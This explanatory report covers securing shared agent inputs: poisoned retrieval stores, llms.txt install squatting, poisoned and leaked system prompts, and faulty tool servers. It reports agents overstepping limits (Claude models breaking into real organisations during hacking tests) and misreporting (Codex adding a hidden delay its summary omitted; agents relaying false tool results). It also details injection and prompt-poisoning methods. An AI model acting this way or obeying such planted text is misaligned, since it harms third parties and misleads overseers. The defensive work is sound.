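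Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and five days later Upstash released a fix that sanitises the rules. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it in a real attack. The download count also overstates the danger, because a poisoned library would have affected only the agents that looked it up. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates the flaw as medium, at 6.4 out of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats that score. Such scores describe the harm to a single victim and don't count how many agents use the same store, so a company needs its own reach table to judge how serious such a flaw is for its agents.

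Shannon explains in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that anyone can still submit a library. The service ranks libraries partly by a trust score, which for GitHub projects depends on signals such as popularity, account age and number of followers. Noma warned that attackers can manipulate such signals. A library also gets a "verified" tick when its owner claims it. The tick shows who controls the library, but the contents may still be unsafe because the owner can be the attacker, as in the ContextCrush attack.

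Customers can protect themselves better by choosing their own sources. Upstash lets them accept only GitHub projects with more than 1,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity, or only projects and organisations on a list they keep. The list is safer because customers control it, whereas an attacker can inflate a star count.

Ordinary businesses may plant text to promote themselves. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 such prompts from 31 companies, which Microsoft researchers found over 60 days in links that people had received by email. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a request to summarise a page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Every prompt came from a real business, and free tools made the buttons easy to build.

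These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. Each link also targeted only the assistant's memory for the person who clicked it, so a successful attempt would bias only that user's assistant. But the invoice company's fourteen agents share their supplier notes. If an agent summarised a supplier's web page and saved a line calling that supplier trusted, all fourteen could read it.

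The invoice company can protect its policy by moving supplier uploads to a separate store. Reviewers would search the uploads for facts about a delivery and the policy store for rules on payment. A policy query then can't retrieve a supplier's page on bank details, however well the page's wording matches the query. This doesn't protect against a careless or dishonest clerk, who is still allowed to edit the policy.

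### Review before admission

Automatic filters can screen new pages with little effort, but they miss false statements that read normally. Zou and colleagues tried removing exact duplicates, but this didn't lower the attack's success rate at all, because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. They also measured perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model, expecting planted text to read oddly. Any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the clean ones.

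Planted commands give a filter something more specific to look for. Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes a classifier that checks each piece of documentation and keeps it out of the index if it appears to contain planted commands or malware. Microsoft suggests searching links for words such as "remember", "trusted source" and "in future conversations", and a company could run the same search on documents before adding them to a store. Neither filter would catch a page that gives the wrong approval limit but contains nothing else suspicious.

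Someone who knows the rules therefore has to read the pages that matter. The company can reduce the work by testing each new page against the two conditions:

1. Collect the 200 most frequent queries from the search logs, and add a few questions that the new page appears to answer.
2. Run them on a test copy of the store, with and without the new page, and list the queries for which it enters the top k.
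3. For each query on the list, have an agent answer with and without the page.
4. Give a clerk every pair of answers that differ.

Most pages will appear for only a few queries, so the clerk has little to read. A page that is supposedly about delivery addresses but appears for queries on bank details is suspicious. If the new page contradicts an old one, the clerk should find out which is right and remove the other, because if both stay in the store, the search could return either one.

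The test can miss a page that an attacker has aimed at a rare query, such as one about a supplier that appears in the logs twice a year. This is why step 1 includes questions drawn from the page itself.

### Fixed versions and outside references

Reviewing a page does little good if someone can change it afterwards. Version pinning addresses this by giving agents a fixed, approved copy of the store. The software records a hash of each page, a short code that changes if even one character does. If a page no longer matches its recorded hash, agents keep using the approved copy until a clerk has checked the new version.

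NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* recommends similar measures for software projects, including fixing the exact version of every library and monitoring agents' instruction files for unexpected changes. NVIDIA's security testers built a malicious code library that wrote a new instruction file for OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. Codex then inserted a five-minute delay into a program and didn't mention the delay in its summary of the changes. Agents trust the pages in a policy store much as they trust instruction files, so a policy store benefits from the same measures.

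Pinning also preserves any error already in the approved copy, and it doesn't protect against changes to material outside the store that a page refers to. A study of llms.txt files, which many websites publish to describe their contents to AI agents, shows how this second problem can happen. Software companies often include install instructions in these files.

Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. On 120 of the sites, one of these files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands of this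 kind.

The errors arose without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which identifies the researchers as the startup Pandex, lists packages that had moved, no longer existed, didn't exist yet or had typos in their names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also lists documentation that an AI model had invented. Anyone could register an unclaimed name and put software under it, and agents that followed the official instructions would then install it.

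To see whether agents would do so, Pandex registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when they ran. Within an hour, a report arrived from the network of a Fortune 500 company. *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, recounts that dozens more followed from other well-known companies and startups. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. They had relied on the same kind of public file, though their companies had no common store of their own.

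Pandex also ran its own trials, asking agents to build a project with a vendor's documentation and software kit. The request didn't mention llms.txt or contain any hidden command. Tom's Hardware reports that GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 on medium effort ran it 30% of the time. These models are much newer than those in *PoisonedRAG*, but training against planted commands may not help them much here, because coding agents look for install lines in a vendor's own documentation.

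In one case, the login service Clerk had published an install command for a package that didn't exist, and an attacker registered the name and uploaded malware before the researchers found the error. Clerk corrected the problem after the researchers warned it. According to Хакер, security software on a developer's machine could easily miss such an installation because it looks like a trusted agent's normal download from a trusted registry.

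A pinned copy of Clerk's file would not have helped, because its text did not change when the attacker registered the name. A reviewer therefore has to follow each reference in a page, check who owns what it points to, and repeat the check at intervals. At the invoice company, a policy page might require reviewers to confirm bank details on a supplier's website. If the supplier stops paying for the web address, a thief can register it and post the bank details given in the forged email. For software, a company can also pin the package itself by recording the hash of a version it has tested.

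A company that pins a file on someone else's website can use the hash to detect a change, but not to check whether the file's owner made it. The llms.txt format has no way to sign a file or verify its author, according to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026). A company can keep its own reviewed copy and have its agents read that instead of the live file.

### A quarantine period

A quarantine period keeps an approved page out of searches for a few days. With a three-day quarantine, an attacker could not upload a false page in the morning and use it to get forged invoices paid that afternoon, because no agent could find the page yet. An attacker who knows about the delay can upload the page earlier, so the company also has to use the time to check the page. It could notify the owner of each policy that the new page concerns, and rerun the query tests after other pages have changed.

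Waiting before using new documents is more useful against faults that someone else may discover. If a company waited a week before using a new library's documentation, it would avoid a malicious entry that another user reported on the second day. The delay gives less protection against a targeted page that nobody outside the company will read.

Quarantine can also be limited to suspicious material. Trail of Bits, a security firm, offers a wrapper for MCP servers that filters their responses and holds suspicious ones for review before they reach the model. This avoids delaying clean content, but the filter may not recognise a false statement.

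A quarantine also delays corrections. If the approval limit in the store is wrong, agents will keep using it for three days after a clerk submits the right one. The company can limit the harm by letting clerks withdraw a page or restore an earlier approved version immediately, while new text still waits.

### Reading passages separately

All the checks so far are meant to keep false pages out. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, a method for limiting the harm from those that get in. Normally the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one of them can influence how it treats the rest. RobustRAG divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer the question once for each group, and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer from its own group.

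Suppose the search returns ten passages about the approval limit, one of them false, and the model answers from each passage separately. If the other nine passages lead to correct answers, a majority vote picks the correct limit. More generally, if the passages are divided into m separate groups, b bad passages can affect at most b groups. If every group without a bad passage gives the correct answer, the majority is correct as long as b is less than m/2.

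That condition is easy to overlook, because some clean passages won't mention the limit at all:

| The ten passages | Votes for the correct limit | Votes for the false limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct, one false | 9 | 1 | Correct |
| Six correct, four false | 6 | 4 | Correct |
| One correct, one false, eight on other subjects | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| All ten from one compromised source | 0 | 10 | Wrong |

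A tie between two conflicting limits is realistic when a policy store gives each rule only once. The tie is still useful because the company can then hold the invoice and ask a clerk. A model that reads the same ten passages together may instead choose one of the limits without mentioning the conflict.

A vote among ten passages will be unanimously wrong if they all come from one compromised source. If each passage independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least five are false, enough to tie or win the vote, is about 0.006%, or one in 16,000. If all ten come from one source that has a 5% chance of being compromised, the vote fails 5% of the time, almost 800 times as often. Having three reviewers repeat the procedure doesn't reduce this risk if their searches return the same ten passages.

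The vote should therefore count sources rather than passages. Suppose eight of the ten passages come from a compromised supplier folder, one from the company's finance manual and one from its purchasing contract. The false limit wins eight to two if each passage gets a vote, but the correct limit wins two to one if each source gets one vote. If all ten passages come from one source, there is only one vote, and the software can treat the answer as unconfirmed. This method requires a reliable record of where each passage came from.

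Different websites aren't always independent sources. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. A fault in a popular plugin could put the same error on thousands of unrelated sites.

Reading passages separately has drawbacks. Ten passages need ten model calls instead of one, so three reviewers for each of 500 invoices a day would need 15,000 calls even if each reviewer asked only one question. The model also can't combine information from different groups. If one page sets the limit at 5,000 euros and another makes an exception for building work, no single reading will apply both. Free-text answers are also hard to count as votes. The RobustRAG paper gives the example of "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", two names for the same mountain that a simple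 count would treat as different answers. It proposes two algorithms for combining such texts.

These drawbacks matter less for a short list of questions with simple answers. The invoice company could use separate reading for approval limits and bank details, where the answer is a number or a yes-or-no and a mistake can send money to a thief. It could put rules and their exceptions on the same page, so each group contains everything the model needs. For bank details, the second source should be one a supplier can't edit, such as a phone number from the original contract.

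## Reviewing and releasing a shared system prompt

The base system prompt has the widest reach of any shared input because every agent that uses it reads it in every task. Models also give it more weight than a retrieved page because developers train them to prioritize system instructions over user requests and documents.

This training is imperfect. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports an audit of 363 language models, each with a secret in its system prompt and an explicit instruction to protect it. Attackers extracted the secret from 296. A company should therefore keep passwords out of its base prompt and assume that outsiders can read the rest. But the audit doesn't show that agents ignore their instructions in ordinary work. The attackers were working hard to make the models break a rule, whereas normally nobody is trying to make agents disregard a clerk's mistaken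 edit.

A base prompt can also contain more rules than an editor can keep in mind. *AISPA* (2026) examines leaked or published system prompts from 88 commercial AI products, in which annotators labelled 2,346 instructions as protecting users, an average of about 27 per product. A new line can weaken one of these instructions without mentioning it.

### Base prompts under other names

Some base prompts come from outside the organisation, because frameworks often include ready-made templates. The software developer Simon Willison describes one example, xAI's coding agent Grok Build, which has one template for the main agent's prompt and another for the subagents that take on parts of a task. A company that builds on such a framework without replacing the templates inherits their wording, and a routine software update can change that wording.

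Many code repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep a project, contain an instruction file that works as a shared system prompt for coding agents. It is usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent joins its system prompt, any such instructions and the user's request into one text before it first calls the model. If twenty programmers work in the repository, all their agents start from the same file.

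Agents don't follow these files consistently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the agent saved changes to the project's history despite a rule against it. In another, it gradually stopped following the rules as a long session filled its context. A bad line in a shared file may therefore cause failures in only some sessions, which makes it harder to recognise as their common cause.

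A company can find all these texts by saving everything the model receives at the start of a task, once for each kind of agent, and comparing the copies. Any passage that appears in several of them belongs in the reach table, whichever file it came from. The copies will also include tool descriptions, which need their own checks.

### What poisoning experiments measure

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, study attacks that change the system prompt itself, so that the damage continues in every later task until someone repairs it. Let M(s, u) be the model's output for system prompt s and user request u. An attacker replaces s with s′, and the attack succeeds if

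$$M(s', u) \neq M(s, u)$$

for the requests the attacker cares about. Guo and Cai tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini on tasks that included MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Poisoned prompts lowered the models' accuracy.

The condition is so broad that it covers repairs as well as attacks. If a clerk corrects a wrong approval limit in the base prompt, the agents' outputs change too. To tell a repair from an attack, a company needs a statement of what the agents are supposed to do.

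The accuracy losses are also hard to interpret because they partly measure how closely a model follows its system prompt. The simplest of Guo and Cai's poisoned prompts reverse the purpose of the task, and a model that then gives wrong answers is following its prompt, as its developers trained it to. A model that is better at following a company's real rules would therefore score worse on this test.

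Guo and Cai also assume that the attacker can already write to the system prompt. Anyone who could edit the invoice company's base prompt could delete the rule on purchase orders without any special technique. The experiment shows that such access is dangerous, but not how an attacker would get it. A company therefore needs to know who can change its prompt.

If a company downloads its system prompt, the prompt's author could be the attacker. Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, consider prompts from public marketplaces that work normally except on questions the attacker has chosen. Their program first has a language model rewrite an ordinary prompt many times and keeps the version that best combines wrong answers to the target question with right answers to everything else. It then alters single words, such as by swapping two letters or substituting a synonym, and keeps each change that helps.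 Poisoning one question this way cost about two dollars. Real system prompts often contain typing errors, so the misspellings look natural, and neither a spelling corrector nor a filter for improbable text reliably stopped the attack.

The damage to other answers varied by model. Pham and Le scored answers out of 100 by how many words they shared with the correct one. With Llama 2 13B, the poisoned prompt scored 33 on reworded versions of the target questions and 67 on 1,000 other questions. An ordinary handwritten prompt scored 85 on the other questions, so a routine test would have shown that something was wrong. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, the score on other questions fell only from 73 to 64. These are old models, and Pham and Le report smaller side effects on the commercial models they tried, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5.

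A test on random questions is therefore weak evidence that a downloaded prompt is safe, because the attacker has tuned the prompt to pass it. Tests can also miss an insider's edit. If someone adds a line that exempts one supplier from the purchase-order rule, and no test invoice comes from that supplier, every test will pass.

### Malicious instruction files and current agents

Newer agents have given less clear results. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented safety checks in code as bad engineering, with one version recommending that the checks be left out and another insisting on it. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on up to 36 programming tasks with and without the files. With the files, the share of secure results differed by −8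 to +6 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

This doesn't show that the files are harmless. Each agent did each task only once in each condition, and a shift of fewer than six tasks out of 36 could have been chance, so a real loss of ten percentage points might have gone unnoticed. Results also varied a lot by chance. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two results was secure, and in exactly half of those 30 it was the one produced without the file.

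Earlier attacks through such files did much more damage. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes AIShellJack, a set of 314 attacks on coding editors that succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. The AIShellJack files told the agent to run a command. Santos de Moura and colleagues used newer models and files that only gave bad engineering advice, and they looked for flaws in the resulting code, so the two results don't establish a trend. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that a planted line can lose its effect among the other lines of a long file. It presents a program that searches for wording that still makes the agent import a software package whose name the attacker controls.

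A company can't rely on its agents to report a bad instruction. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one it said it had left out certain checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning, which a programmer may never open. In 18 sessions a model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but only four of the final messages mentioned the attack. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. On one task DeepSeek decided to disregard the file and still wrote insecure code, though its code without the file had been secure.

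### Two changes to Grok's prompt

The clearest public cases of a bad prompt change come from xAI's Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

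Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites questions about a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. When users objected, Grok apologised and returned to the subject. A single edit to the shared prompt had affected otherwise unrelated conversations.

xAI restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch Grok's replies around the clock. The company already had a review process, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that the person who made the change had got around it. xAI had also blamed an employee's unauthorised edit for an incident that February, when the prompt shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from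 being named as sources of misinformation. A review rule that an employee can bypass gives little protection, so the software that releases the prompt has to enforce it.

The second failure happened without anyone editing the prompt. According to *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July the company updated software that runs before the Grok bot, and the update unexpectedly appended a set of old, discarded instructions to the prompt. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

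xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, tests that remove part of a text to see whether the behaviour changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three instructions they blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. On a thread with extremist posts, these led Grok to join in. Two of the three look harmless on their own, and a reviewer who read them without testing them on hostile threads could easily have approved them.

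xAI deleted the instructions, tested Grok again on simulations of the posts that had set it off, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. This account differs from the explanation that Reid and colleagues gave for Grok's behaviour, which pointed to a permission to make well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. That permission isn't among xAI's three lines. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* even reports it as part of the revised prompt. The Decoder also doubts that a stray instruction is the whole story, given Musk's efforts to shape Grok's politics. Nobody outside xAI has been able to repeat the ablations on the original system.

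By July, xAI was publishing its prompts, but this didn't expose the fault. Willison looked for one of the blamed lines in the published history and didn't find it. Staff updated the public copy by hand, and the instructions had entered through other software, so the published prompt differed from the one Grok was using.

In both cases one bot was answering many people, so there was no agreement among agents that anyone could mistake for success. The failures were also bizarre enough for users to notice within hours. A wrong approval limit in an invoice prompt would also affect every task, but its results would look like ordinary approvals.

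### From an edit to a release

At the invoice company, two administrators can each change the base system prompt alone. The company should make one of them the prompt's owner, who decides what goes into it and knows why each line is there. Other people, including the finance clerks who know the payment rules, can propose changes to the owner. The same person should be responsible for framework templates and instruction files, which otherwise tend to have no owner.

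A second person then reads every change before release, and the release software blocks any version without that person's approval. Under this rule, the employee who limited the purchase-order rule to invoices above 5,000 euros would have had to explain the edit to a colleague. The reviewer should see the whole prompt with the changed lines marked, because a new line can contradict one forty lines earlier. Prompts from a marketplace are hard to review this way because the harm may lie in an odd choice of words, so the company is safer writing its own.

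The version history records each approved text, its author, its reviewer, the reason for the change and the time of release. The Grok case of July shows that a history of the prompt file isn't enough. Just before each call to the model, the software should compute a hash of the standing instructions it is about to send and compare it with the hash of the approved version. If another program has appended something, the hashes will differ and the software can stop the call. Parts that change from task to task, such as the date, have to stay outside the hashed text.

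The next step is to run regression tests, which are fixed cases with known right answers, repeated after every change to check that what worked before still works. For the purchase-order rule, the company would include invoices for 50, 4,900 and 50,000 euros, all without a purchase order, and expect a "hold" each time. Someone other than the person who edits the prompt should maintain the cases, because a dishonest editor could delete the 4,900-euro case along with the rule.

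The tests have to cover each kind of task. Zhu and colleagues put malicious code into 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent was asked to run the project's tests, but in 8.6% when it was asked to fix a bug. A company that tested only bug fixes would badly underestimate the danger. Zhu and colleagues also added security rules to the agent's instructions. The agent warned users more often, but successful attacks didn't clearly become rarer, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. Tests of a new safety rule therefore have to check what the agent does as well as what it reports. Some tests should also use long sessions, because agents sometimes lose track of their rules in them.

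Careful testing can still miss a fault in a system prompt. To make Claude Code less wordy, Anthropic added a line to its system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality before the company released the line on 16 April 2026 with a new model, Opus 4.7. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. In one test, the line about length lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

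Two earlier changes had made the complaints harder to understand. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a separate bug had made the agent lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so quality seemed to be declining in a general way. A company that releases one change at a time can compare results before and after it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the prompt, and it adds a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality.

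Ablation, which means removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests, is also useful before release. If the invoice company's prompt has 40 lines and there are 200 test cases, this takes 8,000 runs. Lines whose removal changes nothing are worth reviewing again. Some will guard against rare events that the tests don't include. A line that exempts one supplier from the rules would also show no effect, and the owner should be able to explain why it is there.

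### How long one agent should go first

Staged release means giving a change to a few agents first and to the rest only after checks. Suppose a company has 20 agents that each complete 50 tasks an hour, and an edit to their base prompt spoils 2% of tasks. If the company changes all the agents at once and notices the problem after 16 hours, the agents will have produced 320 bad results in 16,000 tasks. If it had changed only one agent first, that agent would have produced 16 bad results in 800 tasks over the same period.

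The company also has to notice those 16. Agents make mistakes without any help from a faulty prompt, and here the normal error rate is 5%. In 800 tasks the company expects 40 errors anyway, with a standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation, of

$$\sqrt{800 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 6.2$$

The 16 extra errors are about 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number, which would rarely happen by chance. After only four hours, however, the agent has completed 200 tasks, and the company expects 10 errors with a standard deviation of 3.1. The edit has added 4 errors by then, or 1.3 standard deviations, so the total of 14 looks like normal variation.

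Suppose the company stops the release if errors are more than two standard deviations above normal. This would wrongly stop about 2.5% of harmless changes. The chance of stopping the faulty one depends heavily on the length of the trial:

| Trial with one agent | Tasks | Normal errors | Extra errors from the edit | Standard deviations | Chance of stopping the edit | Extra errors if all twenty agents had changed |
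|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 200 | 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 24% | 80 |
| 16 hours | 800 | 40 | 16 | 2.6 | 68% | 320 |
| 48 hours | 2,400 | 120 | 48 | 4.5 | 98% | 960 |

Even the 16-hour trial would let this edit through about one time in three. In general, if p is the normal error rate, d the increase caused by the edit and n the number of tasks, the extra errors amount to

$$z = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{p(1-p)}}$$

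standard deviations. To keep z the same for a fault half as common, the trial needs four times as many tasks. The time matters only through n, so four agents over four hours give the same evidence as one agent over 16, with the same expected number of bad results. A longer trial has the advantage of covering tasks that come up only at night or at the end of the month.

These figures assume that somebody checks every result. If a clerk checks one in ten, the 16-hour trial supplies 80 results instead of 800, and the extra errors amount to only 0.8 standard deviations. Slow deployments also produce too few results. The invoice company's agents each complete about 75 reviews a day, so one agent would need about 11 days to reach 800. The company could shorten this by running the new prompt on old invoices whose correct outcomes it knows, without letting the agent make payments.

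The company can also make the trial safer by assigning no more than one agent with the new prompt to each invoice, since it pays only if all three reviewers approve. If the edit makes that agent approve an invoice that the other two hold, the company doesn't pay, and the disagreement is a sign of the fault. If all three had the new prompt, they would all approve the invoice and the company would pay it.

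A trial of this kind won't detect an edit that concerns a single supplier, because one or two extra errors don't noticeably change the error rate. The second reader has to find that edit by reading the prompt.

### Rollback

If the trial goes badly, or a fault turns up later, the company returns to the previous version. Anyone on duty should be able to do this at once without a second approval, because the earlier text has already passed review. Anthropic took four days to withdraw its line about length, and spent most of that time finding it. A company that can't yet tell which change caused the fault can undo all recent changes before searching for the cause.

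After the company changes the prompt file, an agent in the middle of a task may still have the old instructions in its context, so the company also has to stop and restart running tasks. Payments, notes and summaries that agents produced under the faulty prompt will remain and need a separate clean-up.

The July failure at xAI shows a risk of keeping old versions. Instructions that the company had discarded were still in its software, and an unrelated update reactivated them. Old prompts should stay in the version history, where the programs that assemble the live prompt cannot read them, and restoring one should require a deliberate choice by a person. The hash check should accept only the version now in use, because discarded prompts were once approved too.

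## Checking shared tools and their settings

A clerk can read a policy page or a system prompt before any agent uses it. Tools are harder to review, because a tool produces its answer only when an agent calls it, and the answer depends on code, settings and outside services that can change between calls. A shared tool can fail all the agents that call it in four ways:

- It returns wrong data.
- It gives agents more access than the company intended.
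- Its description misleads the model.
- It hides an error behind a plausible default.

### Cents that agents read as euros

Suppose the exchange-rate firm updates its service, and the invoice company's conversion tool starts returning amounts in euro cents, without a unit. At 1.20 dollars to the euro, an invoice for 60 dollars is worth 50 euros. The tool returns 5,000, which all three reviewer agents still read as euros. They convert the purchase order, also for 60 dollars, with the same tool and get 5,000 again. Because the figures match, they approve the invoice, and the company pays 4,950 euros too much.

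Comparing the two figures can't reveal the fault, however large it is. Let r be the exchange rate in dollars per euro and k the factor by which the tool is wrong. An invoice for I dollars and a purchase order for P dollars then match if

$$\frac{kI}{r} = \frac{kP}{r}$$

which is true whenever I equals P, because k cancels. It also cancels when a reviewer adds up the converted lines of an invoice and compares the sum with the converted total. To detect k, a reviewer needs an amount in euros that did not come from the tool, such as last month's bank payment to the same supplier.

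An approval limit can also expose the error. If a clerk must sign every payment above 20,000 euros, any invoice worth more than 200 euros now appears to exceed the limit, and the clerk will soon see a 10,000-euro invoice listed at a million. An error in the opposite direction would be more dangerous. If the tool's figures were 100 times too small and the company paid invoices in their original currency, an invoice for 1.2 million dollars would appear as 10,000 euros and need no signature.

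The agents can see both the 60 dollars and the 5,000, so a capable model might notice that something is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then altered every number the tool returned. When the altered numbers were between 2 and 101 times too large or too small, agents reported them as the answer in 24.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 54.7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Half of the altered numbers also had the wrong sign, which made them easier to spot, so an error of a factor of 100 with the correct sign might fool agents more often.

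Without the tool, the models solved 85% of these problems correctly. But they can't work out today's exchange rate themselves, so they have less reason to doubt a tool's converted amount. In a separate web search experiment, Yang, Song and colleagues found that agents accepted false results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

Calling a misconfigured tool again doesn't help, because it applies the same wrong setting each time. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the source tables intact so that agents could check them. On 118 tasks, the success rate of GPT-based agents fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. A second attempt often corrected the answer when only the first result was false, but when later results could also be false, agents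 sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents with a persistently misleading tool can do worse than agents that get no tool results. This suggests that a company should switch off a tool it suspects, even if that delays its foreign invoices.

### More access than intended

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that its customers' agents could work with their data. A bug, apparently present from the first day, could let users see other organisations' data. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and notified customers on 16 June. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. There was no sign that anyone had looked at another organisation's data.

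Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query a company's databases, had several access flaws in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) describes one in which the server checked permissions for each tool under the newest version of the protocol but not under three older versions it still accepted. A client with read-only permission could therefore run administrators' tools. Every agent sharing such a server had this extra access, whatever its settings specified.

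A second flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, let a crafted request send the toolbox to addresses inside the company's own network. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that the toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (October 2026), which covers Syed Anas Mohiuddin's research on this and similar flaws, reports that Google fixed the problem by blocking unsafe addresses and letting companies list the ones they allow.

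A tool that uses MCP doesn't necessarily enforce permissions. Mohiuddin points out in a draft standard, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026), that the specification sets no binding security requirements. Developers decide how users log in and what a server may do in the database behind it. Researchers at the internet company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three widely used ones. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* attributes these vulnerabilities to missing or faulty checks between server and database.

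### Anthropic's open test environment

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Its partner Irregular built some of the environments. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

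On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of them, across three incidents. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Claude did not need to break out of its test environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

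The first search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, which dated from January. This brought the total to seven harmful runs and the longest delay in detection to about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

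Shared exposure can far exceed shared harm, as only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, were harmful. This isn't the failure rate of models that found the open connection, because many runs may never have used it. In three of the four incidents, the model had also run into trouble with its intended target. One model had failed to find the hidden text after some 1,800 actions, and another lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. The third accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work.

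Four of the seven harmful runs used the same exercise and the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, and the model attacked the real company in all four runs. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the incidents, so the shared exercise, prompt and model were enough to produce the same mistake four times.

The amount of harm also depended on the model. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system:

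| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

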